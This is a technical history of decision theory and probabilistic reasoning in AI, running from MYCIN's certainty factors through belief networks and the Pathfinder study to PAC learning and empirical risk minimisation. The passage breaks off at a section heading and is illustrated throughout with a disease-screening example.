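# Probability and decision theory for managing the risk of wrong actions in machine learning since the 1980s

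## Background on choosing actions under uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among actions when their results depend on facts the chooser doesn't know. The standard method is to assign probabilities to the unknown facts and a number to how bad each possible result would be, then choose the action with the lowest average badness, weighted by the probabilities. Mathematicians, economists and statisticians gave this method its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s. From about 1980, artificial intelligence researchers used it in programs that had to make diagnoses and recommendations from incomplete evidence. Machine learning later made it possible to estimate the probabilities from data instead of getting them from experts.

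### The recipe and a screening example

A decision problem begins with a list of actions and a list of states, which are the ways the world might be. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, a condition the philosopher Johanna Thoma includes in the general form of the problem. Each pair of an action and a state has a loss, a number for how bad it is to take that action when that state is true. Economists usually work with utility, which measures how good a result is. A loss is a utility with the sign reversed, so minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected utility.

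Suppose a clinic screens people for a disease whose prevalence among those screened is 10%. A model estimates the probability that a patient has the disease from their age, history and blood values, and the clinic then decides whether to treat the patient. The loss is 9 for missing a case, 1 for treating a healthy person, and 0 for a correct decision.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
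| Treat | 0 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 9 | 0 |

Suppose the model gives a patient a probability of 0.3. Treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Withholding treatment is a mistake only if the patient is ill, and its expected loss is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. In general, for an input x, an action a and states s:

expected loss of a = Σ P(s | x) × L(a, s), summed over all states s.

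The Bayes decision rule is to choose the action for which this sum is lowest. Here that means treating the patient, even though the patient is more than twice as likely to be healthy as ill. Acting on the more likely state would mean not treating, which has a much higher expected loss.

With these losses, the two actions tie at a probability of 0.1, which is also the prevalence. For a clinic without a test, treating everybody and treating nobody therefore have the same expected loss, 0.9 per person. The model can reduce this loss only by distinguishing patients at higher risk from those at lower risk. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.3 to 300 of 1,000 people and 1/70 to the other 700, and both probabilities are accurate, so that 90 people in the higher group are ill and 10 in the lower. Under the Bayes decision rule, the clinic treats the 300, of whom 210 do not need it, and misses 10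 cases. The total loss is 210 + (10 × 9) = 300, or 0.3 per person.

That last figure is the rule's risk, meaning its expected loss under a stated data distribution, which is the joint probability distribution of inputs and outcomes (here patients' measurements and their true condition). Risk depends on the choice of loss as well as on the patients. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the common loss that assigns 1 to any error and 0 otherwise, which makes risk equal to the probability of a wrong classification. The clinic would minimize this risk by treating nobody, which would produce 100 errors per 1,000 people, compared with 220 under the Bayes decision rule for the clinic's own losses. But all 100 errors would be missed cases, and by the clinic's own losses the total loss would be 900 instead of 300.

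### Why expected loss, and whose losses

The best-known argument that a rational person should maximise expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who asked in 1944 when a person's preferences between gambles would lead her to choose as if she were doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out their four conditions. She can compare any two gambles (completeness). Her preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity). No outcome is so bad that she would refuse even the smallest chance of it in exchange for a likely gain (continuity). If two gambles share a component, that component does not affect which she prefers (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

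The proof also shows where losses such as 9 for a missed case and 1 for an unnecessary treatment could come from. If a doctor considers one unnecessary treatment exactly as bad as a one-in-nine chance of a missed case, with no error otherwise, then the loss from a missed case is nine times the loss from an unnecessary treatment. The unit is arbitrary, so losses of 18 and 2 lead to the same decisions.

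Transitivity is easy to defend, because somebody with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with what she started with, minus the money. Independence is harder to defend, because many sensible people violate it. In a version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble on a draw from 100 tickets, which pays $2,400 on 66 tickets, $2,500 on 33 and nothing on one. Many take the certain sum. When the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, although the only change is to a part that the two options have in common. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when he met Allais in Paris, and then revised them until they were consistent. Others keep their answers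 and reject independence.

The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory matters most for a clinic. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed gambles with known chances, as in a casino, whereas Savage assumed only preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. From six axioms about those preferences, he derived both a utility function and a unique probability function. A person who satisfies the axioms therefore behaves as though she had assigned a probability to every state and maximised expected utility.

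Savage's axioms require choices to be consistent with one another but, as Binmore stresses, they do not require accuracy. A roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy them, and so could a clinic whose model outputs 0.3 for a group of patients of whom one in a hundred is ill. Savage also confined the theory to what he called small worlds, in which the decision-maker can consider every consequence before acting, and called its use elsewhere "preposterous". In a passage that his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he conceded that it is humanly impossible to plan a picnic or play a game of chess by considering every consequence in advance.

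Decision theory takes the losses as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets aside the question of which values are appropriate, and *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), an introduction for AI researchers by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, likewise starts from a given set of beliefs and preferences. If the loss from a missed case were 2 instead of 9, leaving the patient with probability 0.3 untreated would have an expected loss of 0.6, against 0.7 for treatment, and the recommendation would change from treating to not treating. No quantity of medical records can settle whether 2 or 9 is right. Somebody has to decide how bad a missed case is, and if they misjudge it, even a perfectly accurate model can recommend the wrong action.

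### Known knowns, known unknowns, unknown unknowns

Early research in artificial intelligence did not centre on this recipe. Thomas Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) divides the field's history into three periods by the kind of ignorance researchers tried to handle. In the period of the known knowns, from 1958 to 1984, they worked on theorem proving, planning in fully observed toy worlds, and games such as checkers and chess. A chess program has complete information about the board, so the best move is uncertain only because the program has not finished searching.

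Around 1980, researchers turned to problems such as medical diagnosis, where a program can observe symptoms and test results but not the disease itself. This began the period of "known unknowns", such as whether a patient has the disease, which the model includes as variables and assigns probabilities. In the method that came to dominate, researchers name the uncertain variables, define a joint probability distribution over them, and condition on whatever the program observes.

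Dietterich believed that the field had since entered a third period, of unknown unknowns, in which systems must also cope with things their models leave out. He gave two reasons why researchers could not solve this problem by building a complete model. First, no list of an action's preconditions or consequences is ever finished. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but its tailpipe must also be free of potatoes. Second, a learned model's error rate roughly rises with the model's complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous data set. He concluded that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

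The historical record is less tidy than this division. His own first two periods overlap by four years, and Henrion and colleagues point to diagnostic programs from 1959 and 1968 that were explicitly Bayesian. On their account, many AI researchers knew about decision theory early and dropped it, partly because they thought it was hopelessly intractable and not expressive enough to capture what human experts know. The interest in decision theory in the 1980s was therefore partly a revival. The division is still useful because it separates uncertainty that the expected-loss formula can include from uncertainty that the formula has no term for.

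### The data distribution and the ways it can change

Learning from patient records requires an assumption about how past patients relate to future ones. The usual assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each patient, past or future, is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Under this assumption, a model's average loss on a large enough batch of past patients not used in training is a good estimate of its average loss on new patients.

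Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution on which developers trained or tested a model and the distribution on which it is used. Researchers have been slow to agree on names for its kinds. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found papers that defined covariate shift as a shift that leaves the relation between input and outcome unchanged, and another that defined it as a change in that relation. The definitions below follow the usage that has since become common and start from the clinic's figures of 300 people at 0.3 and 700 at 1/70.

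**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of inputs while the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. Suppose the clinic starts inviting older people, and the share of patients with a probability of 0.3 doubles to 60%. Each patient's probability is still correct, so the best action for each patient doesn't change. But the risk rises from 0.3 to about 0.47 per person, so a budget based on the old figure will be too low.

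That case is mild because it assumes the model was right about older people. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a worse one. A start-up that some of the textbook's authors advised was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had too few healthy volunteers of that age, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the patients from the students almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, but it would have been of little use on real patients.

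**Label shift** (or prior probability shift) is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Suppose the clinic uses its model in a region where the prevalence is 2%. As before, 90% of ill people and about 23% of healthy people get the higher score. Among 1,000 people, that is 18 ill and about 229 healthy, so a patient for whom the model still outputs 0.3 has a true probability of about 0.07. Treating such a patient has an expected loss of 0.93, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.66. Because the model's output hasn't changed, the clinic keeps treating these patients, and its total loss over the whole population is higher than if it treated nobody.

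A change in prevalence alone does not distinguish covariate shift from label shift, because it can occur under both. In the example of the older patients, prevalence rose from 10% to about 19%. The two shifts differ in what stays fixed, and judging that requires some idea of what causes what. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the outcome and label shift for problems where the outcome produces the inputs. They place medical diagnosis in the second group because diseases cause symptoms. Screening is harder to classify because most screening models would use both age, which is not an effect of the disease, and blood markers, which may be.

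**Concept shift** is a change in the probability of the outcome given the same input. A health authority might lower the blood value at which the disease counts as present, so that 100 of the 700 low-scoring people now have it instead of 10. Leaving a low-scoring person untreated then has an expected loss of 1.29, against 0.86 for treatment. The incoming measurements would look the same, so only fresh diagnoses would reveal the change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example: if every cat became a dog overnight and every dog a cat, with the photographs unchanged, no method could detect the change from the photographs. Learning a classifier that still works after such a change is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate, and every correction for shift rests on an assumption of this kind.

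A **novel category** is an outcome or a kind of input for which the model has no label. Suppose a second disease appears that produces similar blood values and that the standard treatment makes worse. The model still divides a probability of 1 between "disease present" and "disease absent", and the loss table has no column for the new disease. The expected losses of 0.7 and 2.7 are therefore summed correctly but omit a possible state. This is the simplest case of Dietterich's unknown unknown, and more careful calculation with the existing probabilities cannot correct it.

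The clinic's risk of 0.3 per person depends on the model, the losses and the particular population of patients, as does any guarantee about how often, or how badly, such a system will go wrong. For each guarantee, we therefore need to know which distribution it refers to and how much of it still holds when the patients come from a different one.

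## How probability replaced certainty factors in expert systems

To apply the Bayes decision rule, a diagnostic program needs the probability of each disease given a patient's findings. In the 1970s, developers of such programs often had no suitable data, so they asked specialists to estimate the probabilities. They called their programs expert systems, meaning programs that perform about as well as a human expert within a narrow field. Many of these developers gave up on probability early in the decade and invented their own scoring rules. The best known were the certainty factors used in a program called MYCIN. During the 1980s, a group of researchers, including some in the laboratory of MYCIN's inventor, argued for returning to probability.

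### Why the early Bayesian programs lost favour

A program that uses Bayes' theorem multiplies the prevalence of each disease by the probability that somebody with that disease would show the patient's findings, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The problem is that this takes so many probabilities. If a patient can have any combination of n diseases, there are 2^n possible diagnoses, and for each the program needs a probability for every combination of m findings. Henrion and colleagues put the total at 2^n × (2^m − 1), not counting the prevalences, which is more than a billion for ten diseases and twenty findings.

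Developers reduced the number of probabilities they needed by assuming that each patient has exactly one disease and that findings are conditionally independent given the disease. The second assumption means that once the disease is known, seeing one finding doesn't change the probability of another. Ten diseases and twenty findings then need only 200 conditional probabilities and 9 prevalences. Some of these programs did very well. One for acute abdominal pain, which de Dombal and colleagues tested in 1974, averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians.

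Critics nicknamed the method "Idiot's Bayes" because it assumes findings are independent, when real findings are often related. In the screening clinic, a high score is about 3.9 times as common among ill people as among healthy ones, so it raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 3:7, a probability of 0.3. Suppose the clinic adds a second blood marker that always rises and falls with the first. The second marker adds no information, but a program that assumes independence multiplies the odds by 3.9 again and gets a probability of 0.62.

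In his foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), MYCIN's inventor, Edward Shortliffe, recalled that researchers had tried probability but tended to abandon it. They thought that the independence assumption made it inaccurate, that experts would have to assess too many conditional probabilities, that large tables of them were hard to revise, and that exact calculation took too long. Henrion and colleagues add that many of the early programs had poor interfaces and did not fit the way doctors worked, so even a program that diagnosed better than physicians could go unused.

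### How MYCIN combined evidence

MYCIN was a program for diagnosing bacterial infections. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, such as "if an organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps, then it may be *Staphylococcus*." Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion. A factor of 1 meant that the evidence proved the conclusion, −1 that it disproved it, and 0 that it made no difference.

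When two rules with factors x and y bore on the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as follows:

- x + y − xy, if both are positive;
- x + y + xy, if both are negative;
- (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|), if their signs differ.

David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985, online 2013) gives an example about personality. Liking parties supports the conclusion that someone is an extrovert with a factor of 0.8, and liking solo backpacking trips counts against it with a factor of −0.5. For a person who likes both, the combined factor is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If another rule links being an extrovert to doing social work with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN multiplies the two factors to get 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for doing social work.

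Developers liked certainty factors because they could add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, and because experts did not have to say how common a disease was. But as Henrion and colleagues point out, MYCIN used the factors in place of relative probabilities when it chose a treatment, which amounts to assuming that all infections are equally common. Prevalences can differ by several orders of magnitude. Mononucleosis is fairly common and Hodgkin's disease is rare, but the two can look alike in a lymph node biopsy.

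### What certainty factors assume

Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan originally defined a positive certainty factor as the rise in probability divided by the largest possible rise, and a negative one as the fall divided by the largest possible fall. Heckerman showed that under this definition the final probability depends on the order of the evidence. For example, suppose the initial probability is 0.4 and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. The probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41 if the favourable evidence comes first, but falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76 if the unfavourable evidence does.

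He therefore dropped the definition and started from the properties that MYCIN's designers had wanted, such as that the order of the evidence should not matter and that a factor of 0 should change nothing. He found that the functions of probabilities with these properties are those that rise with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. One of these functions reproduces MYCIN's formula exactly. In the personality example, a certainty factor of 0.8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5, and a factor of −0.5 to a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the ratios, as Bayes' theorem requires for independent evidence, gives 2.5, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.6.

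When MYCIN combined evidence for a single conclusion, it used Bayes' theorem without the prior probability. This omission matters when someone must decide whether to treat a patient. In the screening clinic, evidence with a combined factor of 0.6 raises the probability of disease from 0.1 to about 0.22, and treatment has a lower expected loss than no treatment. In a region with a prevalence of 2%, the same evidence raises the probability only to about 0.05, and treatment has the higher expected loss.

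The result also showed that certainty factors rely on a stricter independence assumption than the one critics of the Bayesian programs had complained about. The evidence must be conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This generally fails when there are three or more competing hypotheses, because "false" is then a mixture of different cases. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986, online 2013), illustrate this with three urns. One contains white and black balls in equal numbers, one only white, and one only black. Somebody draws from one of the urns, putting each ball back. A black ball on the first draw does not change the probability that this is the mixed urn, so its certainty factor is 0. After a white ball, a black one proves that it is the mixed urn, so the factor is 1, and no single factor for the rule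 "if black, then mixed urn" can be right in both situations.

They argued that attaching degrees of belief to rules undermined modularity, the main selling point of rules. In logic, a rule about parallel lines stays true whatever other rules developers add, but the proper strength of a rule with a degree of belief depends on what else is known. Developers could still add and remove such rules without stopping the program, but the old numbers might no longer be correct.

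MYCIN also handled chains of rules badly, because its formula ignores what follows when an intermediate conclusion is doubtful. Suppose that people who are not extroverts are less likely to do social work, with a factor of −0.4. Somebody known only to like solo backpacking is then less likely to be a social worker. Heckerman's version gives −0.2, but MYCIN gives 0. According to Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1985, online 2014), MYCIN's developers also asked experts for something close to the probability of the disease given the evidence, then combined the answers as if they were changes in belief. The developers of INTERNIST-1, an internal medicine program, made the same mistake.

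### The dispute over probability

This showed only that one popular alternative to probability was a restricted form of it, not that an expert system should use probability. Peter Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) made the larger claim that AI researchers' many schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". Cheeseman thought his colleagues had rejected probability because they took it to mean a frequency in a long run of similar cases, which a program often doesn't have. If probability is instead a measure of belief given some information, an expert can supply a probability for any clearly stated proposition.

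In *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty* (1985), Holtzman and Breese added an argument based on decisions. They cited the statistician Dennis Lindley, who had shown under weak assumptions that any measure of uncertainty that does not behave like probability will sometimes recommend an action that is certain to leave the decision-maker worse off. They applied this result to probability's two main rivals at the time, fuzzy sets and the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief.

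Lotfi Zadeh, who had introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, replied that probability deals with sharply defined events, while much of what experts know is vague. "Most patients with high blood values are quite ill" sets no exact boundary for "high" or "quite ill", and the vagueness remains even if we know every patient's measurements. Zadeh represented such words by degrees of membership, so a blood value might be high to degree 0.7. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), Cheeseman answered that fuzzy methods use the same representation as the corresponding probabilistic ones, and that where the calculations differ, the probabilistic ones assume less. Zadeh was right that vagueness differs from uncertainty, but decision analysts, who apply decision theory to practical problems, usually remove the vagueness before asking for a number. In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*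 (1987, online 2013), for example, Max Henrion defined "temporary damage" for an expert system about apple trees as a 25% reduction in this year's fruit.

Glenn Shafer objected in 1987 that most applications do not provide all the inputs a Bayesian analysis needs, and argued that his belief functions could work with less. A Bayesian who gives a disease a probability of 0.3 must give its absence 0.7. With belief functions, evidence can support the disease to degree 0.3 and leave the other 0.7 uncommitted, because a weak sign of illness is not necessarily a sign of health. Shafer did not defend MYCIN's style of rules, though. He thought someone has to design the structure of any argument from probabilities, and that a loose collection of rules doesn't provide that structure.

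A method that leaves some belief uncommitted may not determine which action to take. Suppose evidence supports disease to degree 0.05 and health to degree 0.75, with 0.2 uncommitted. If we read these as limits on a probability, the patient's chance of being ill is between 0.05 and 0.25. The clinic's two actions are equally good at a probability of 0.1, which falls within this range, so the clinic needs another rule to choose between them.

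The theorems supporting probability also had a gap. Ernest Davis observes in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that they establish only that some probabilistic model exists for a rational reasoner, not that a useful one does. Shafer's complaint about inputs therefore went unanswered until somebody showed how to build a large probabilistic model from a manageable number of judgments.

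### Belief networks

Belief networks, also known as Bayesian networks, did most of that work. Judea Pearl developed them during the 1980s, along with several others, and his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* became the standard account. A belief network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain variable and arrows run from some variables to others, never forming a loop. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the joint distribution is the product of the tables:

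P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

Missing arrows save work because, given the values of its parents, a variable is conditionally independent of all the other variables that come before it in the network. Experts can often judge whether variables are independent more easily than they can give a number. Unlike Idiot's Bayes, a network assumes only the independence its builders believe in.

Heckerman and Horvitz use an example by Kim and Pearl, in which a burglar alarm can go off because of a burglary or an earthquake. The network has arrows from burglary (B) and earthquake (E) to alarm (A), and no arrow between the two causes:

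P(B, E, A) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E).

A full joint distribution over three yes-or-no variables needs 2³ − 1 = 7 numbers. The network needs 6: one for burglary, one for earthquake, and four for the alarm, one for each combination of its causes. The gap widens quickly as we add variables. With a neighbour's phone call that depends only on the alarm, and a radio report that depends only on the earthquake, the full distribution needs 31 numbers and the network needs 10.

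The same network handles a kind of reasoning that the rules could not. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each have a probability of 0.01 on a given night. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 after a burglary alone, 0.3 after an earthquake alone, 0.93 after both and 0.001 after neither. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.01 to about 0.70. If the owner then learns that there was an earthquake, this probability falls to about 0.03, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" would need a different strength in each case, but Bayes' theorem gives both answers from the same tables in the network.

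Arrows usually run from cause to effect, which Henrion and colleagues consider to have a second advantage. The probability that a disease produces a symptom reflects how the disease works, so it tends to hold in different places. The probability that a symptom indicates the disease also depends on how common the disease and other possible causes are. If the screening clinic stores the prevalence separately from the probability of a high score given disease, its staff can replace 10% with 2% in the new region and get the correct 0.07 for high-scoring patients, but only under label shift.

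A variable with many causes is still a problem, because each extra yes-or-no parent doubles its table. A common remedy is the "noisy-OR" assumption that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. Then n causes need only n numbers, or n + 1 if the effect can occur without any of them, instead of 2^n. Late-season growth in the apple-tree network had three possible causes, and Henrion found that four numbers gave almost the same table as the eight that the plant pathologist had originally assessed.

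That network, which has about 30 variables, also shows how a mistaken independence judgment can be corrected. The pathologist first said that records of cold weather influenced both cold damage in an orchard and reports of damage in the region, and that nothing else connected the orchard damage to the reports. On reflection, he decided that they were also connected by whether the region had actually suffered cold stress, which nobody could observe directly. Adding this as a hidden variable restored the independence.

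Calculating a probability from a compact model can still take a lot of computation. The obvious method adds up the joint distribution over every combination of the unobserved variables, and 30 yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations. If there is at most one path between any two nodes, an algorithm by Kim and Pearl finds the probabilities by passing messages along the arrows, in time proportional to the number of variables. Most real networks have several paths between some of their nodes. Exact methods for these networks group the variables into clusters, and the work grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in general networks is NP-hard, so there is very probably no algorithm that is fast on all of them. Large, densely connected networks need approximations, which introduce errors.

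### Influence diagrams

A belief network gives probabilities but not a recommendation. Influence diagrams, which the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson described in 1981, add nodes for decisions and for the value of the result. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker will know the variable's value when choosing. In the screening clinic's diagram, arrows run from disease to score, from score to the treatment decision, and from both disease and treatment to the loss. A program solves the diagram by applying the Bayes decision rule to each possible score.

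When there are several decisions, the calculation starts from the last and works backwards. Henrion and colleagues give the example of a heart patient who must decide whether to have an angiogram, an imaging test that shows the extent of the arterial disease, and then whether to have surgery. The value node combines years of life, quality of life and cost. The calculation that compares surgery with no surgery also shows how much the test result is worth, known as the value of information, and therefore whether the test is worth its price.

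In the apple-tree project, the decision was whether to apply a fungicide, and the value was the total cost to the grower in dollars. The pathologist had overestimated what the fungicide was worth in some typical cases. After going through the system's calculation in detail with Henrion, he concluded that it was right and changed his mind. An expert can evidently judge the parts of a problem well and still combine those judgments badly.

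### The Pathfinder comparison

Heckerman worked on Pathfinder, a program to help hospital pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. His group first used its own method, inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, then switched to Bayes' theorem without telling the pathologist whose knowledge the program contained. After a few cases the pathologist exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" His reaction gave Heckerman reason to doubt the claim, made by some researchers at workshops in the 1980s, that the choice of method made little difference in a large real system.

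Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988, online 2013) reports a formal test. Pathfinder then covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features. All three methods used the same probabilities from the same expert:

- Simple Bayes assumed that features were conditionally independent given each disease.
- The odds-likelihood method also assumed independence given the absence of each disease, as certainty factors do, and rescaled the results to sum to 1.
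- The "naive Dempster–Shafer" method took the probability of the disease given each single feature and combined these with the formula that MYCIN used for positive evidence.

Heckerman randomly drew 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to the expert. A trainee pathologist looked at the slides and recorded the features. The expert gave his own probabilities for the diseases using only this list. He then saw the output of the three methods, unlabeled and in random order, rated each from 0 to 10, and gave his probabilities again. The gold-standard diagnosis was the one with the highest expected utility under this second set of probabilities.

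To compare mistakes as different as two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics and an untreated cancer, Heckerman measured utilities in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. The expert imagined having one disease and being diagnosed with another, then said what risk of death he would accept to be healthy again. For minor harms, the expert named a sum of money, which Heckerman converted at $10 per micromort, the median of the expert's answers about small risks. Grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook cut the number of disease pairs from 2,601 to 676, but assessing them still took about 20 hours.

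Two cases dropped out, leaving 24. In the results below, excess loss is the loss beyond that of the gold-standard diagnosis, with each case weighted by how common its disease is.

| Method | Gold-standard diagnosis matched | Mean excess loss (micromorts) | Expert's mean rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 of 24 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 12 of 24 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

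The difference of about 10,000 micromorts equals an extra 1-in-100 risk of death for each patient. The losses varied greatly from case to case, but the difference was significant at the 0.004 level in a permutation test, which checks how often randomly relabelling the results would produce a gap this large. The difference in loss between the other two methods was not significant.

Heckerman traced the poor result to two faults in the naive method. A feature that rules out a disease should reduce its probability to zero, but the method leaves the score unchanged. The method also counts the disease's prevalence again with every feature. For a disease with a prevalence of 10%, three features that carry no information would raise the score to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27. Heckerman offered this early attempt by one group to apply Dempster–Shafer theory as a warning about novices, so the comparison is weak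 evidence of how well the theory works when experts apply it.

The figures above come from choosing the most probable disease. Heckerman also used simple Bayes to choose the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, but the excess loss fell only from 831 to 811. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability was already on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so taking utilities into account made little difference. In the screening clinic, by contrast, acting on the more probable state triples the loss.

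The study covered one domain, and a single expert supplied the knowledge, the utilities and the gold standard. The score therefore measured how well each method reproduced his judgment from his own probabilities, not how well it matched the patients' true diagnoses. Excluding the two cases also favored the winning methods, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood. The expert had found the cases' feature lists confusing, but both methods had also failed on them, giving every disease a probability of zero. Heckerman claimed only that the choice of method can affect performance in a real system, and the result supports that claim.

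The choice between certainty factors and probabilities may not matter in every system. MYCIN had performed as well as human specialists despite its faults, and its diagnoses were generally the same with the certainty factors switched off, as Ng and Abramson note in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (1990, online 2013), apparently because they depended mostly on its rules. Pathfinder was more sensitive to its numbers. Ng and Abramson ran a later version of it, a belief network, on 60 classic cases, and it got 98.3% right. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005 to the conditional probabilities, accuracy fell to 90.0%, and at 0.1 it fell to 61.0%. Such noise can greatly distort very small probabilities, since adding 0.005 to 0.001 multiplies it by six. Even so, a program this sensitive to its probabilities needs a reliable source for them.

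### From experts to data

Pathfinder's developers had shown that experts could supply the probabilities, though it took considerable effort. Heckerman used tools that let the expert compare two similar diseases at a time and group diseases for which a feature was equally likely. He built the structure of the full network in about 40 hours and cut the probability assessments from 75,000 to 14,000, which was still a large number for one branch of pathology.

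In the 1990s researchers increasingly estimated the numbers from records instead. If the structure is fixed and the records are complete, this is mostly counting. For example, the probability that the alarm sounds after an earthquake alone is estimated as the fraction of nights with an earthquake but no burglary on which it sounded. Rare combinations are harder to estimate because the records may contain no examples. With the probabilities above, a burglary and an earthquake coincide on only one night in 10,000, so even several years of records may not include one. Bayesian methods handle this by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of earlier cases. As real cases accumulate, they gradually outweigh the estimate.

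Learning the arrows is harder, because three variables allow 25 networks and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. In 1992 Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits published a method that scores a structure by how probable it makes the recorded cases, and adds arrows one at a time until the score stops improving. Their search still relied on some expert knowledge, because it needed the variables in a fixed order, with causes before effects. In 1995 Heckerman, Dan Geiger and David Chickering described how to start from an expert's whole network and use the data to revise it.

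Simple Bayes could also be learned from data instead of by questioning experts, and more easily, because its structure is fixed in advance and only the frequencies need counting. Under the name naive Bayes, it became a standard method for classifying documents and filtering spam.

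## Learning from data as risk minimisation

A program can get its probabilities by counting cases in records, but the counts don't show how well it will do on patients outside those records. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers defined successful learning as low expected loss on new cases. Computer scientists came to this definition by asking what a machine can learn in a reasonable time, and statisticians by asking when a sample average is a reliable guide to the population.

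### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) treats learning as acquiring a program without explicit programming. In his model, the learner receives random examples of a concept, drawn from a distribution it knows nothing about. It must find a rule that agrees with the concept on almost all cases from the same distribution, in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The model allows a small probability of failure, because an unlucky draw of examples can mislead any learner.

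This became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose we know the urn holds ten types of marble and want to find out what they are. One type may be so rare that no reasonable sample would include it. But by Valiant's formula, about 2,900 random draws, or 2 × 100 × (10 + ln 100), are enough to be 99% sure that the types we have missed together make up less than 1% of the urn, whatever the proportions.

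Valiant's basic model assumes that some rule is right about every case. No such rule exists for the screening clinic, where 90 of the 300 patients with the higher score are ill. In his *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* (early 1990s, online 2017), David Haussler accepted this criticism and returned to statistical decision theory for a more general model, which he published in full in 1992. He replaced the perfect rule with an arbitrary joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and he replaced the count of errors with any loss L(y, a) for taking action a when the outcome is y. The learner looks for the decision rule with the lowest expected loss. Valiant's problem is the special case in which the action is a guess, every wrong guess has a loss of 1, and a perfect rule exists. The clinic's problem, with losses of 9 and 1, also fits the model.

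### True and empirical risk

Vladimir Vapnik had been working on the statistical side of the question since around 1970, at first with Alexey Chervonenkis. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, starts from two quantities. The true risk of a rule h is its expected loss under the data distribution:

R(h) = E[L(y, h(x))].

Nobody can calculate this, because nobody knows the distribution. The empirical risk is the rule's average loss on n training examples:

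R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)).

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data, R̂, in the hope that its expected loss on new data, R, is also low. Many older methods, including least squares and maximum likelihood, are instances of it.

A rule with low empirical risk can still have high true risk, because the same records are used to choose the rule and to grade it. Suppose a clinic has records of 20 patients and tries a million rules that guess at random. Each rule has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of being right about all 20 patients, so on average about one will have a perfect record, yet it will be wrong for half of all new patients. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that, as the data grow, empirical risk minimisation reliably finds the lowest true risk if and only if the empirical risk converges to the true risk uniformly, meaning for all the rules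 at once.

### A bound for a finite set of rules

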